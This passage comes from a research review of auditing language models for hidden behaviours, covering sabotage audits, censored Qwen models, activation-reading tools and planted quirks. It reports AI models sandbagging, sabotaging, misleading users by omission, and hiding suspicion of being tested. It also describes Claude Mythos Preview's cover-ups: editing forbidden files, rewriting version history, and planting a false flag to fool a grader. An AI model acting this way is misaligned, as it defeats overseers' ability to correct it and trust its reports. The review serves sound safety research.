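Other failures occurred because the agent misinterpreted a tool's output. One set of models, when given an impossible problem, writes code that merely returns the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder returned relevant features, for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent also misread Petri's summaries, which plainly described one model's rising enthusiasm over a conversation, and mistook the enthusiasm for flattery. The judge in the test without an agent knew the answer, which made clues much easier to recognise. Results from such a judge, or from researchers who planted the secret themselves, probably overstate how much a tool would help an auditor.

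Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) encountered a similar problem with far more evidence in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They made five models from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide it. An automated auditor then generated about 2,100 transcripts and scored them. Its overall report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the other two models' sabotage, but it lost this information when it combined thousands of summaries, many of which described milder misbehaviour. A human researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours.

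The gap may therefore depend as much on the auditor as on the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that how a tool is packaged for the agent, for example with a helper model, may matter less as agents become more capable. The agent's instructions may matter too. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) compares Petri auditors given different background resources about coding agents, and concludes that what they elicit can depend on that context.

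The white-box tools in *AuditBench* also had a limitation that a better agent couldn't overcome, because the sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle returned readings only from a fixed set of 50 generic prompts. The agent couldn't apply them to a conversation it had just found suspicious, whereas it could give the helper model a hint and request 100 new samples on any subject. If a behaviour appears only when someone asks about AI regulation, readings from generic prompts may contain little trace of it. The black-box tools worked better as built, but the comparison doesn't show how well the activation-reading methods would do if the agent could choose the prompts.

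Even fixed readings sometimes pointed the agent to the right topic. One model is sceptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turns to specific laws. In the version trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs using chat alone. Given sparse autoencoder features about AI governance, it asked about AI policy and succeeded in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 with the activation oracle, and in 15 with either prefill or raw text completion with a helper, so reading activations was useful here but not necessary.

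### Where the audits and the toy secrets disagree

Activation reading looked much stronger on the gender model, where both the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle usually led to the right answer, than in *AuditBench*, where the sparse autoencoder barely helped and the oracle helped only on some models. The tests differed in more than the secret. For the gender model, the researchers knew where to read and asked for one of two answers. The *AuditBench* agent had no category to ask about and no good place to look, and it had to describe a behaviour in its own words. The gender-model scores are better understood as showing what activation reading can achieve when an auditor already knows roughly what to ask.

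The audits and the toy tests both show that it is useful to watch what a model does. A second model could usually work out a Taboo model's word from its hints, and the *AuditBench* agent detected flattery when the model flattered it, so neither needed the model to confess. The audits also suggest that prompts outside the assistant's usual role work mainly where training has left a gap.

User persona sampling fits this pattern only in part. It failed on the Llama version of the model that exploits reward models, yet with a helper it was among the best tools in *AuditBench*, on models built from the same Llama and also trained not to confess. One likely reason is that the first test counted only messages that mentioned reward models, while in *AuditBench* a message could help without revealing anything by itself. The models that praise Anthropic's researchers wrote messages from users who claimed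 to work there, which led the agent to compare how the target treated staff from different companies. With this tool, the agent named the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the white-box tools helped.

In Cedar's case, by contrast, probes were more informative than questioning. Cedar's text was designed to match that of an honest, weaker model, so questions and transcripts gave the blue team almost no evidence, while the probes responded on test after test. The team also read Cedar's activations while it was sandbagging. Reading activations should have the greatest advantage in this situation, where a model acts on its secret without revealing it in its words. Even so, the team cleared the wrong model despite having the right signal.

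## Secrets that nobody planted for a test

In the auditing games, researchers planted the secrets in the models. Some released models also withhold or misstate facts they have learned, although nobody built them as test cases. The clearest examples are open models that Chinese developers trained to censor political topics. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested many of the usual elicitation methods on such models.

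### Models that censor what they know

They worked mainly with Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a smaller model from the same family that always writes out its reasoning before answering. On subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, both models often refuse, change the subject or state falsehoods, but they sometimes answer correctly. When asked a question about the family of the dissident Liu Xiaobo, Qwen3-32B wrote in one reply that the Chinese government protects the rights of all citizens, and in another that the authorities monitored his relatives and that friends who spoke out risked their careers.

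Even a rare correct answer is good evidence that the model knows about a topic. A model that had never learned about it could describe it correctly only by luck, and luck doesn't explain correct names and events across dozens of questions. If the model never mentions a fact, however, it may never have learned it.

An auditor could infer the gender model's planted secret from its advice, but secrets like Qwen's knowledge of Tiananmen may not affect the model's answers on any other subject, so an auditor has to get the model to state them.

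GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 topics, and Qwen3-32B answered each one five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using ten to tune their techniques and 90 for the test. A false answer scored 0 and a refusal 50, so the selection favoured questions that Qwen answers falsely over ones it declines to answer.

The reference facts came from GPT-4.1 mini, which does not censor these topics. It answered each question 20 times, GPT-5.2 split the answers into separate claims, and Gemini 3 Flash checked each claim. The claims that passed and appeared at least three times became a list of over 1,500 facts. Because one language model checked another's claims, any error the two share would remain in the list.

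The researchers then collected ten replies per question with each technique. Gemini 3 Flash scored each reply's honesty from 0 to 100, based on accuracy and completeness, and recorded which facts the reply mentioned or contradicted. A fact counted as recovered if more of the ten replies mentioned it correctly than contradicted it.

| Technique | Qwen3-32B: honesty score | Qwen3-32B: replies with a falsehood | Qwen3-32B: facts recovered | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking: honesty score | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking: replies with a falsehood | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking: facts recovered |
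|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 36.6% | 68.8% | 17.2 | 45.4% | 26.5% |
| Text completion without a chat template | 62.9 | 16.9% | 85.1% | 34.8 | 29.4% | 60.9% |
| Few-shot examples | 66.1 | 20.7% | 85.9% | 25.8 | 48.4% | 49.7% |
| Prefill | 53.4 | 29.0% | 77.4% | 23.1 | 48.3% | 36.7% |
| User persona sampling | 37.9 | 40.6% | 53.6% | 15.5 | 14.9% | 18.4% |
| Honesty instruction in the system prompt | 52.3 | 35.2% | 76.1% | 19.8 | 36.2% | 26.9% |
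| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 32.9% | 77.3% | 40.2 | 37.0% | 73.2% |
| Refusal removal | 55.2 | 23.4% | 85.7% | 26.1 | 57.8% | 42.5% |
| Steering | 59.5 | 24.8% | 84.9% | 25.9 | 46.4% | 39.5% |

GPT-4.1 mini scored 94.0 on the same questions, and 3.9% of its replies contained a falsehood. This score is a natural upper limit because the facts came from the model's own answers.

Simply asking Qwen3-32B the same question ten times recovered 69% of the facts, and the best techniques recovered about 86%. But an auditor without the list of facts would still have had to decide which of the conflicting replies to believe.

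### Why some techniques worked

The best black-box techniques took the model out of an ordinary, single-question chat. In one of them, text completion, the researchers removed the special tokens that mark a conversation and gave the model a document to continue. In the document, a "censored Chinese AI" avoids the question, a commentator criticises its answer, and the text stops after the label "Unbiased AI:", leaving the model to write the unbiased answer. This prompt states that there is censorship to get around, so it suits an auditor who already suspects what the model is hiding. It also makes the count of falsehoods hard to interpret, because the model sometimes wrote false statements as examples of what the censored system would say.

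The few-shot technique filled the conversation with 16 questions about common misconceptions and the model's own correct answers. Unrelated chat in the same position also raised honesty noticeably, so the examples seem to work mostly by making the conversation longer, and less by demonstrating truthfulness. Honesty started to fall at 32 examples. The much longer prompt of invented disclosures that Cywiński and colleagues had used on their planted secrets had little effect here, so the same general idea can work on one kind of secret and fail on another.

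For honesty fine-tuning, the researchers trained each model on conversations in which a user asks whether the previous reply was honest and the assistant answers truthfully. None of this data concerned the censored topics, so it could not have taught the models the missing facts. For the smaller model, the share of facts recovered rose from 26% to 73%. But training on ordinary chat data also increased truthfulness, except when DeepSeek had written the answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from disrupting the censorship training, or from making the model's values less like its developer's.

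Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\bar{h}_{\text{honest}} - \bar{h}_{\text{deceptive}})$$

The two averages come from pairs of short conversations in which the user tells the model to be either accurate or inaccurate, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Refusal removal edits the weights to delete the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. This almost eliminated refusals on both models, but on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking it also raised the share of replies with a falsehood from 45% to 58%. A model that stops refusing can still repeat the official account, so an auditor who measures only refusals could wrongly conclude that the method worked.

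Of these three white-box techniques, only fine-tuning beat the best black-box technique, and only on the smaller model. All three change what the model writes. The researchers also tried reading the activations directly with SAEs trained on ordinary web text and chat. They removed every passage with a keyword about the censored topics from the text used to describe the features, so that the descriptions would not reveal the answers. On a question about how members of Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, organise abroad, one feature concerned the distribution of leaflets, which is relevant because members often hand them out. But most features only reflected words already in the text, and the researchers found no evidence that SAEs elicited the facts effectively. They report no results for the logit lens.

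The failure is less surprising than it would be for a Taboo word. An answer about what happened to a dissident's family involves several people and events, and a list of active features doesn't show how they are related. Writing the official account may also not have required the model to represent the missing facts.

### Where prefill and the user's voice failed

Prefill, which supplies the first words of the reply, worked moderately well on Qwen3-32B but poorly on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which always reasons before it answers. The researchers inserted the end-of-reasoning marker at the start of the reply, but the model reasoned anyway. Its honesty score rose only from 17 to 23, and slightly more of its replies contained a falsehood. The researchers regard this as a genuine limitation of prefill on models that never learned to answer without reasoning. The limitation matters beyond this experiment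 because a model that reasons after the supplied opening has a chance to return to its usual answer.

User persona sampling did worse than asking normally. The smaller model wrote very short user messages with hardly any facts. Qwen3-32B usually finished the user's message and went on to write a reply, which was still censored. Unlike in the gender model, the user here is asking for information, which may be why writing in the user's voice revealed so little.

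### What remained false

No technique removed all the falsehoods. The lowest rate on Qwen3-32B was 17%, with text completion. The smaller model's rate of 15% with user persona sampling is not a better result, because those messages contained only about 9% of the facts.

Some of the remaining falsehoods are probably mistakes rather than censorship. Liu Xiaobo's wife is Liu Xia, and Qwen3-32B sometimes named her correctly. In other published samples, produced after techniques had weakened its censorship, it called her Zhang Lili, Wang Jie or Zhu Yu. Hiding her name would serve no purpose once the model had described her house arrest, so it most likely failed to recall the name. Researchers know what a model learned when they planted the secret themselves, but here they know only what is true, so a wrong answer could mean that the model is concealing the fact, can only partly recall it or never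 learned it.

The two strongest black-box techniques also worked on much larger open models. Text completion raised the honesty score of DeepSeek-R1-0528 from 15 to 83, and few-shot examples raised it to 77. Qwen3.5-397B's score rose from 27 to 76 with text completion and to 51 with few-shot examples. With text completion, only 5.6% of DeepSeek-R1's replies contained a falsehood, close to GPT-4.1 mini's 3.9%. The researchers left out steering and fine-tuning because of the models' size, so these results don't show that black-box techniques work better than white-box ones on large models. The researchers also acknowledge that censorship training may be unusually easy to get around. A developer who expected an audit could also train against both techniques.

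### Detecting the false answers

An auditor who can't get the truth may still want to know which answers to distrust. Casademunt and colleagues tested several detectors on the models' ordinary replies, using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of untruthful replies a detector flags and the share of truthful replies it leaves alone:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{true positive rate} + (1 - \text{false positive rate})}{2}$$

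Guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini judges the reply | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The censored model judges the reply as another model's | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The censored model says whether its last reply was inaccurate | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Linear probe on the censored model's activations | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The best result without an uncensored model came from showing the censored model its own reply as if another model had written it. Qwen3-32B flagged 81% of its untruthful replies this way and 8% of its truthful ones. The smaller model did much worse when it had to judge the reply as its own, and admitted to lying more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones. A model can therefore flag a falsehood attributed to another model but defend it as its own.

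The test is easier than the name "lie detection" suggests. A reply with a low honesty score that mentioned few of the facts could count as untruthful even if it contained no false claim. Noticing that a reply avoids the question requires no hidden knowledge. The main results also exclude replies on which the measures disagreed, although other definitions gave broadly similar results.

The researchers trained the linear probes on 306 pairs of conversations that had identical assistant words and differed only in whether the user told the assistant to be truthful or untruthful. They set the threshold so that the probes would flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests. On censored topics, the probe for Qwen3-32B flagged 86% of untruthful replies but also 43% of truthful ones. The probe may have responded partly to the sensitive subject or to how the model handled it.

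The probe for the smaller model flagged only 3% of truthful replies, but the published rates suggest that the test set had only about 31 truthful replies from this model, so one more or one fewer flagged reply would change the figure by about three percentage points. On the ten development questions, both probes ranked untruthful replies above truthful ones only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Probes take much less compute than a second round of questions and might help choose which replies to check, but these results don't support relying on them alone.

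### Predicting ordinary behaviour

Unlike censorship, much of the odd behaviour in released models has no known theme. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether activation-reading tools, including the activation oracles Karvonen had helped develop, are useful for explaining such behaviour.

The starting prompts came mostly from real conversations with chatbots. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 read 30 replies to each prompt and looked for unexpected behaviour. It then changed one part of the prompt, collected 30 new replies and measured whether the behaviour still occurred. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies. It treated "max" as the upper limit of the numbers the function can return, although the code adds "min" to the result. The input names caused this error, which occurred in only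 1 of 30 replies after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

These experiments provided questions with known answers. A separate agent, Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers used only clear cases, in which the measured change was either at least 50 points (positive) or at most 15 (negative). There were 1,294 such cases for Gemma 3 27B.

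The agent answered either from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of one tool. The activation oracle answered its questions about a chosen part of the transcript. A natural-language autoencoder, which translates an activation into a free description, or an SAE gave readings at up to 32 token positions per use. The researchers scored each combination by the probability that the agent rated a positive case above a negative one, where 0.5 is chance:

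| Evidence available to the predictor (target: Gemma 3 27B) | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript alone | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With an SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools clearly hurt Gemini. Results on Qwen3-8B were similar, including when that model reasoned before answering. When the researchers varied the number of tool uses and token positions, Opus's score with a tool was always between 0.012 below and 0.004 above its score from the transcript alone. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

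The tools returned relevant information but rarely linked it to the behaviour. In three of 479 positive cases, the natural-language autoencoder's output included an explicit statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour. Most of its less direct clues were already visible in the transcript. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. Opus judged this case correctly from the transcript alone. When it also had the autoencoder's descriptions, which mentioned famous streamers, it wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference.

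The tools also sometimes helped Opus. Gemma once wrongly explained a fragment of code as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising it. The descriptions repeated this explanation at every token and never mentioned the surrounding code, which suggested that Gemma was reciting a memorised association. Opus then correctly predicted that the error would persist without the surrounding code. These successes did not outweigh the errors, and overall the autoencoder made Opus predict too often that an edit would have no effect.

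This tests explanation rather than secret elicitation, and most of the behaviours involve no concealment, but it is still relevant to how well the tools would work on unplanted secrets. A Taboo model's secret word does not appear in the prompt, so it stands out when it appears in a tool's output. In Karvonen and colleagues' cases, the cause was usually visible in the prompt, and the missing information was which of the many visible features mattered. A natural secret could resemble either kind. A hidden fact might stand out like the Taboo word, while detecting a tendency to deceive certain users would require linking a feature of the conversation to what the model does.

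The researchers did not let the predictor change the prompt, because that would have given it the answer. An actual auditor can change the prompt, and a full investigation cost one or two dollars. When a cheap experiment can settle a question, reading activations has to offer something the experiment doesn't. Questions that no prompt edit could settle are harder, such as whether a model suspected a test without mentioning it.

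### When the model explains itself

Unplanted behaviour also includes models' false accounts of their own choices. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning described the show as a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 replies, so its position had mattered far more than its fame. Asking the model for its reason would have produced the wrong answer, though the model was probably not trying to hide the right one.

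Karvonen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both became about as accurate as Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. To test whether the models were using information that only they had, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The training made the models' answers more useful, but there was no sign that they were using such information.

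### What developers report about their own models

A system card is a developer's report on a new model and the tests run on it. Anthropic's cards now include readings of activations. In the alignment assessment for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another. These audits cover some of the most capable models in use or close to release, and nobody planted the behaviour they examine for the audit. But they are the developer's own reports, mostly about closed models that outsiders can't examine in the same way, and there is no independently known answer to check a reading against.

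The newsletter writer kenhuangus recounts that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card appeared in April 2026, sometimes broke a rule during internal testing and then covered it up. In one case, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then altered the version history to hide the edits. In another, it used a prohibited method to get the exact answer to an estimation problem, then tried to disguise its accuracy. When Anthropic examined the model's activations with an SAE, features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active.

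The transcript alone would probably have exposed both incidents. In one, a reviewer could see the actions that changed the version history. In the other, the model reasoned that its answer should not be "too accurate", according to monkfrom.earth's *Claude Mythos system card*. The SAE made an innocent explanation less likely, but a feature's name can be misleading, as with the ordinary Llama's refusal feature in the sandbagging game. A concealment feature might also respond to the subject of hidden file changes, whatever the model's purpose.

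The SAE may be more useful for finding such incidents than for interpreting them. They occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, too rarely for people to find them by reading transcripts at random. *Section 4b*, by hugobowne, describes how Anthropic used features for concepts such as deception to monitor transcripts from training. A feature used this way doesn't have to be right every time, because a reviewer can check what the model did in each transcript it flags.

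In another case from the Mythos Preview card, the model wrote a false report into a program. It had used macros, a kind of embedded script, despite a restriction on them. At the top of the program, it defined a variable called No_macro_used and set it to true. Nothing else in the program used the variable. akulakov's *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning* reports that Anthropic examined this moment with an activation verbalizer, which turns activations into written descriptions. The descriptions mentioned a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and a grader that probably checked for the restriction. The model's visible reasoning contained nothing about this.

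Comparing the instructions with the program would have revealed the false statement without any white-box tool. The verbalizer also supplied a motive, which the comparison would not have done, but that motive is the first explanation many readers would think of. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of some odd behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, which named the same cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts, and usually in all ten. The verbalizer could have read the motive from the activations, but a plausible description doesn't prove that it did.

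Some false reports can be detected without reading the model's activations. *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (dave-engineer, 2025) describes a case from the model's system card in which testers gave the model a search tool whose results the user could not see, then inserted invented results about Anthropic. The model misled the user by leaving information out. The user had no way of knowing this, but anyone with the full transcript could find the omission by comparing the search results with the reply.

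Suspicion of being tested is different, because a model can have it without showing it. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview* quotes the card's estimate, based on white-box analysis, that the model privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. Since a transcript alone doesn't show unexpressed suspicion, reading activations has the most to offer on this kind of question, but its errors are also hardest to measure here.

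The estimate depends heavily on those errors. If a tool reports suspicion in a share $q$ of transcripts, detects a share $s$ of real cases and raises a false alarm in a share $f$ of the others, the true share is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose that $q$ is 29% and $s$ is 80%. The true share would be about 27% if $f$, the rate of false alarms in the other transcripts, were 10%, but about 7% if $f$ were 25%. Calculating $f$ directly requires transcripts in which the model is known to have had no suspicion. Intervening on the activations gives a partial check, and Anthropic's card includes an experiment that inhibits the model's internal representations of being tested. If that changes the model's behaviour, the representations affect it, even if their exact meaning remains uncertain.

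The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 makes a similar claim about awareness of wrongdoing. Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that it "is aware that these actions are transgressive". Logs can confirm the actions, but the awareness is inferred from activations. A model could represent the idea of breaking a rule because it recognises that its own action breaks one, or because the rule is in the prompt. A developer would need to respond differently in each case, since only the first suggests that the model understood the limit and went ahead.

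## Whether planted secrets are a fair test

Most success rates for secret elicitation were measured on secrets that researchers planted themselves, and these tests can favor either white-box or black-box methods. A planted secret may be easier to read in the activations than one that arose in ordinary training, which would make the logit lens and other white-box tools look better than they are. It may also be easier to get the model to reveal a planted secret in its output, which would inflate the success rates of prefill and other black-box methods. Either bias could reverse which kind of method ranks higher.

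Both errors can arise with the same model. In *AuditBench*, white-box tools helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents, and these models also revealed the most in raw text completion.

### Traces in unrelated text

Cywiński and colleagues had already found that planted secrets can be too easy to read, when a draft of their benchmark trained without ordinary chat made white-box tools look too strong. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed how widespread the problem is in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which examined 33 model organisms made from seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave bad medical, financial or sporting advice, six were Taboo models, and one had learned to love cats from lists of numbers. All were made by narrow fine-tuning,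 which means training on examples that share a subject or purpose.

The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. At each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations at the middle layer:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} \left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

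If fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles its special subject, these averages would reveal little about that subject. The researchers read the averages with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a word-repetition prompt so that the model outputs the word the vector suggests. They also added the average difference to the model's activations while it answered unrelated requests.

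Between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens at the best position were relevant to the training, depending on the type of model organism. For the model trained to express love for cats, these tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling the risk to make returns.

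An agent built on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been trained for. With these readings and five questions to the models, it identified at least the broad objective for 91% of the model organisms. With the readings but no questions, it managed this for 82%. An agent without the readings managed it for 39%, even with 50 questions. Both agents did worse on specific details, such as the individual false facts. The first identified them for 30% of the models and the second for 1%.

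Taboo models were the exception. The black-box agents did very well on them because the models' responses openly revealed that they had been trained to play a guessing game. The responses left out the secret word but showed what kind of secret the models had. An auditor of a commercial model would normally lack that information.

Several comparisons suggest that the traces are unrealistically strong. Specialising a model for a field such as medicine left weaker traces, and the kind of broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left few or no readable ones. For ten of the models with false facts, Minder and colleagues also compared each model with a version that had not yet been trained to chat. The difference included the whole effect of chat training as well as the planted facts, but the agent identified the facts about as well as before.

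They suspected a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time, without checking whether the text calls for it. To test this, they removed the fine-tuned model's shift along the average difference and left everything else in place:

$$\tilde{h} = P\,h^{\text{original}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{tuned}} \qquad\qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\top}}{\lVert \bar{\delta} \rVert^2}$$

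The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along $\bar{\delta}$. If $\bar{\delta}$ points along the first coordinate, and the original and fine-tuned activations are $(2, 5)$ and $(7, 4)$, replacing the fine-tuned activation's part along $\bar{\delta}$ with the original's gives $(2, 4)$. This change made all three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, but it made the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the constant shift helped in training and did harm elsewhere. The result for Gemma 3 1B on ordinary text was unclear, because replacing its activations along almost any direction did some damage.

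Minder and colleagues tried to weaken the traces by mixing ordinary web text into the training data. With 40,000 invented documents, adding one web passage for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2 out of 5. But the extra text made the false facts harder to instil, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns its planted objective.

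### The same quirk from different training

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters when the resulting behaviour is the same. They planted three harmless quirks: a set of eight false facts about baking cakes (such as an oven temperature of 450°F), a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to military matters. The models were OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, each with about a billion parameters.

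The researchers chose OLMo because its developers have published its entire training process, so they could repeat one stage with fewer than 2.5% of the examples changed or added. The model then learned the quirk along with everything else. That stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. For the other versions, they fine-tuned the finished model on preference pairs, sample conversations or invented documents, with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. They also twice retrained the OLMo models with the cake facts, using the same data in a different order, and trained five more submarine models on newly generated data, bringing the total to 61 models.

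They also trained 96 "students". Each student started as a clean copy of one of the two base models and learned from the replies of a teacher that had a quirk and was made from the other base model. Most of the teachers came from the 61 trained models, and the rest had only been instructed to show the quirk.

A quirk that appears more often would be easier to find whatever the training method, so the researchers adjusted the amount of training until all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often. They measured this on 435 prompts about the relevant subject. The OLMo version trained as part of the normal process showed the cake facts in 30.6% of its replies, the Italian preference in 11.5% and the submarines in 80.5% (the original OLMo already mentioned submarines in 20.7%). Nearly all other trained versions were within six percentage points of these figures. *AuditBench* did not match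 its models this way, so some of the difference it found between training methods could be due to differences in how strongly the models showed their quirks.

The activation oracle received differences between each model's activations and those of the model it came from, on prompts that didn't trigger the quirk. A language model that did not know the quirk then tried to name it from the oracle's answers:

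| Models with about 1 billion parameters | Average accuracy with an activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, within the normal DPO stage | 10.8% |
| Students of trained teachers, all methods | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on sample conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers fine-tuned with DPO afterwards | 6.0% |
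| Students of teachers trained within the normal DPO stage | 4.8% |

These models behave in nearly the same way, so the oracle's accuracy on a benchmark that used only one training method could have fallen almost anywhere in this range. The figures may also overstate its accuracy, since the researchers took the better of two layers for each model. An auditor who didn't know the quirk couldn't tell which layer had given the right answer.

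Training within the normal DPO stage often made quirks harder to read. Among directly trained models, it gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for both the oracle and steering in nearly every comparison. Results for the logit lens were less consistent, and it worked comparatively well on the Italian preference in the version trained this way. No training method made quirks the easiest or the hardest to read in every combination of quirk, base model and tool.

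Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of their main results. The other tools generally worked better when they could compare the model with the original. The oracle's scores varied greatly across versions of the Italian preference when it had the original model, but were about the same for every version when it didn't. Most of the oracle's successes therefore depended on access to the original model, which an auditor of a finished commercial model may not have.

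Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the students were so much harder to read because they learned only from their teachers' replies, where the quirk appears within the teacher's normal way of writing. The data used to plant quirks directly has an unnatural style, which they think leaves its own mark on the activations. But being harder to read doesn't necessarily make the students realistic, because learning from another model's replies is also fine-tuning on a planted behaviour. The students show that a quirk can be present and hard to read, but not how readable a natural one would be. The versions trained within the normal DPO stage are arguably more realistic, although they imitate only one late stage of training.

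All of these models are very small, and their quirks are harmless. The researchers did not train the models to deny anything. They checked that a language model could rarely guess the quirk from ordinary replies on unrelated subjects, and excluded the models trained on documents about submarines because their quirk was too easy to guess this way. The study therefore shows how training affects attempts to read activations, but provides little evidence about how it affects questioning.

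### The dispute over mixing

The two studies disagree on whether mixing unrelated data into the training data makes a planted secret harder to read. Minder and colleagues found that adding even a little unrelated data reliably weakened the traces. Szablewski and colleagues mixed quirk data and unrelated data in equal amounts, and compared eight pairs of OLMo models. Mixing substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two pairs, raised it in two and made no real difference in four.

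Part of the explanation may be that only the *Lottery* study kept the strength of the behaviour constant. Minder and colleagues fixed the number of invented documents and let the strength of belief vary, so some of the traces may have faded because the models had learned less. Szablewski and colleagues sometimes had to add training to keep the behaviour equally strong. For the cake facts with DPO, the OLMo version without mixing was trained on 2,688 examples. The mixed version was trained on 13,504, roughly half of them about cakes. This extra training on the quirk could restore the traces that the unrelated data had diluted.

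This can't be the whole explanation, because the traces also faded in two models whose belief in the false facts declined much less. The tools differed too. Minder and colleagues relied on Patchscope and steering, while the clearest contrary evidence comes from the oracle. Where the *Lottery* study's logit lens results rose above the noise, they tended to support the earlier finding that mixing makes the traces harder to read. Its steering results were too sparse to settle the question. About 36% of the examples in the main dataset it used for mixing were duplicates, so the unrelated data was less varied than intended. Mixing may still help, but a model trained on mixed data isn't automatically a hard test.

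### When a model explains itself

The opposite error is to plant a secret that the model readily explains. If an auditor learns the secret from the model's own words, a white-box tool can add nothing, and any apparent benefit may come from better questioning. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by fine-tuning 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, and varying whether each copy explained its decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all.

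The three scenarios were buying a car, choosing a film and deciding whether to violate a safety policy. Each prompt contained ten facts, and the decision depended on between one and four of them. In the safety scenario, for example, a model might answer yes only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A truthful copy learned to give those reasons, while a deceptive copy learned to give reasons from a different rule that used none of the same facts. It might cite the user's lack of authorisation, for instance.

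An auditor saw ten inputs with the model's decisions and, in most conditions, the output of one tool on those inputs. GPT-5.1 proposed a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 other inputs to predict the model's decisions. For prefill, the researchers started the model's response with its own decision followed by "because".

| Evidence given to the auditor (all on Gemma 2 2B) | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
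|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| With prefill | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| With the logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| With an SAE | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| With circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| With gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| With relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

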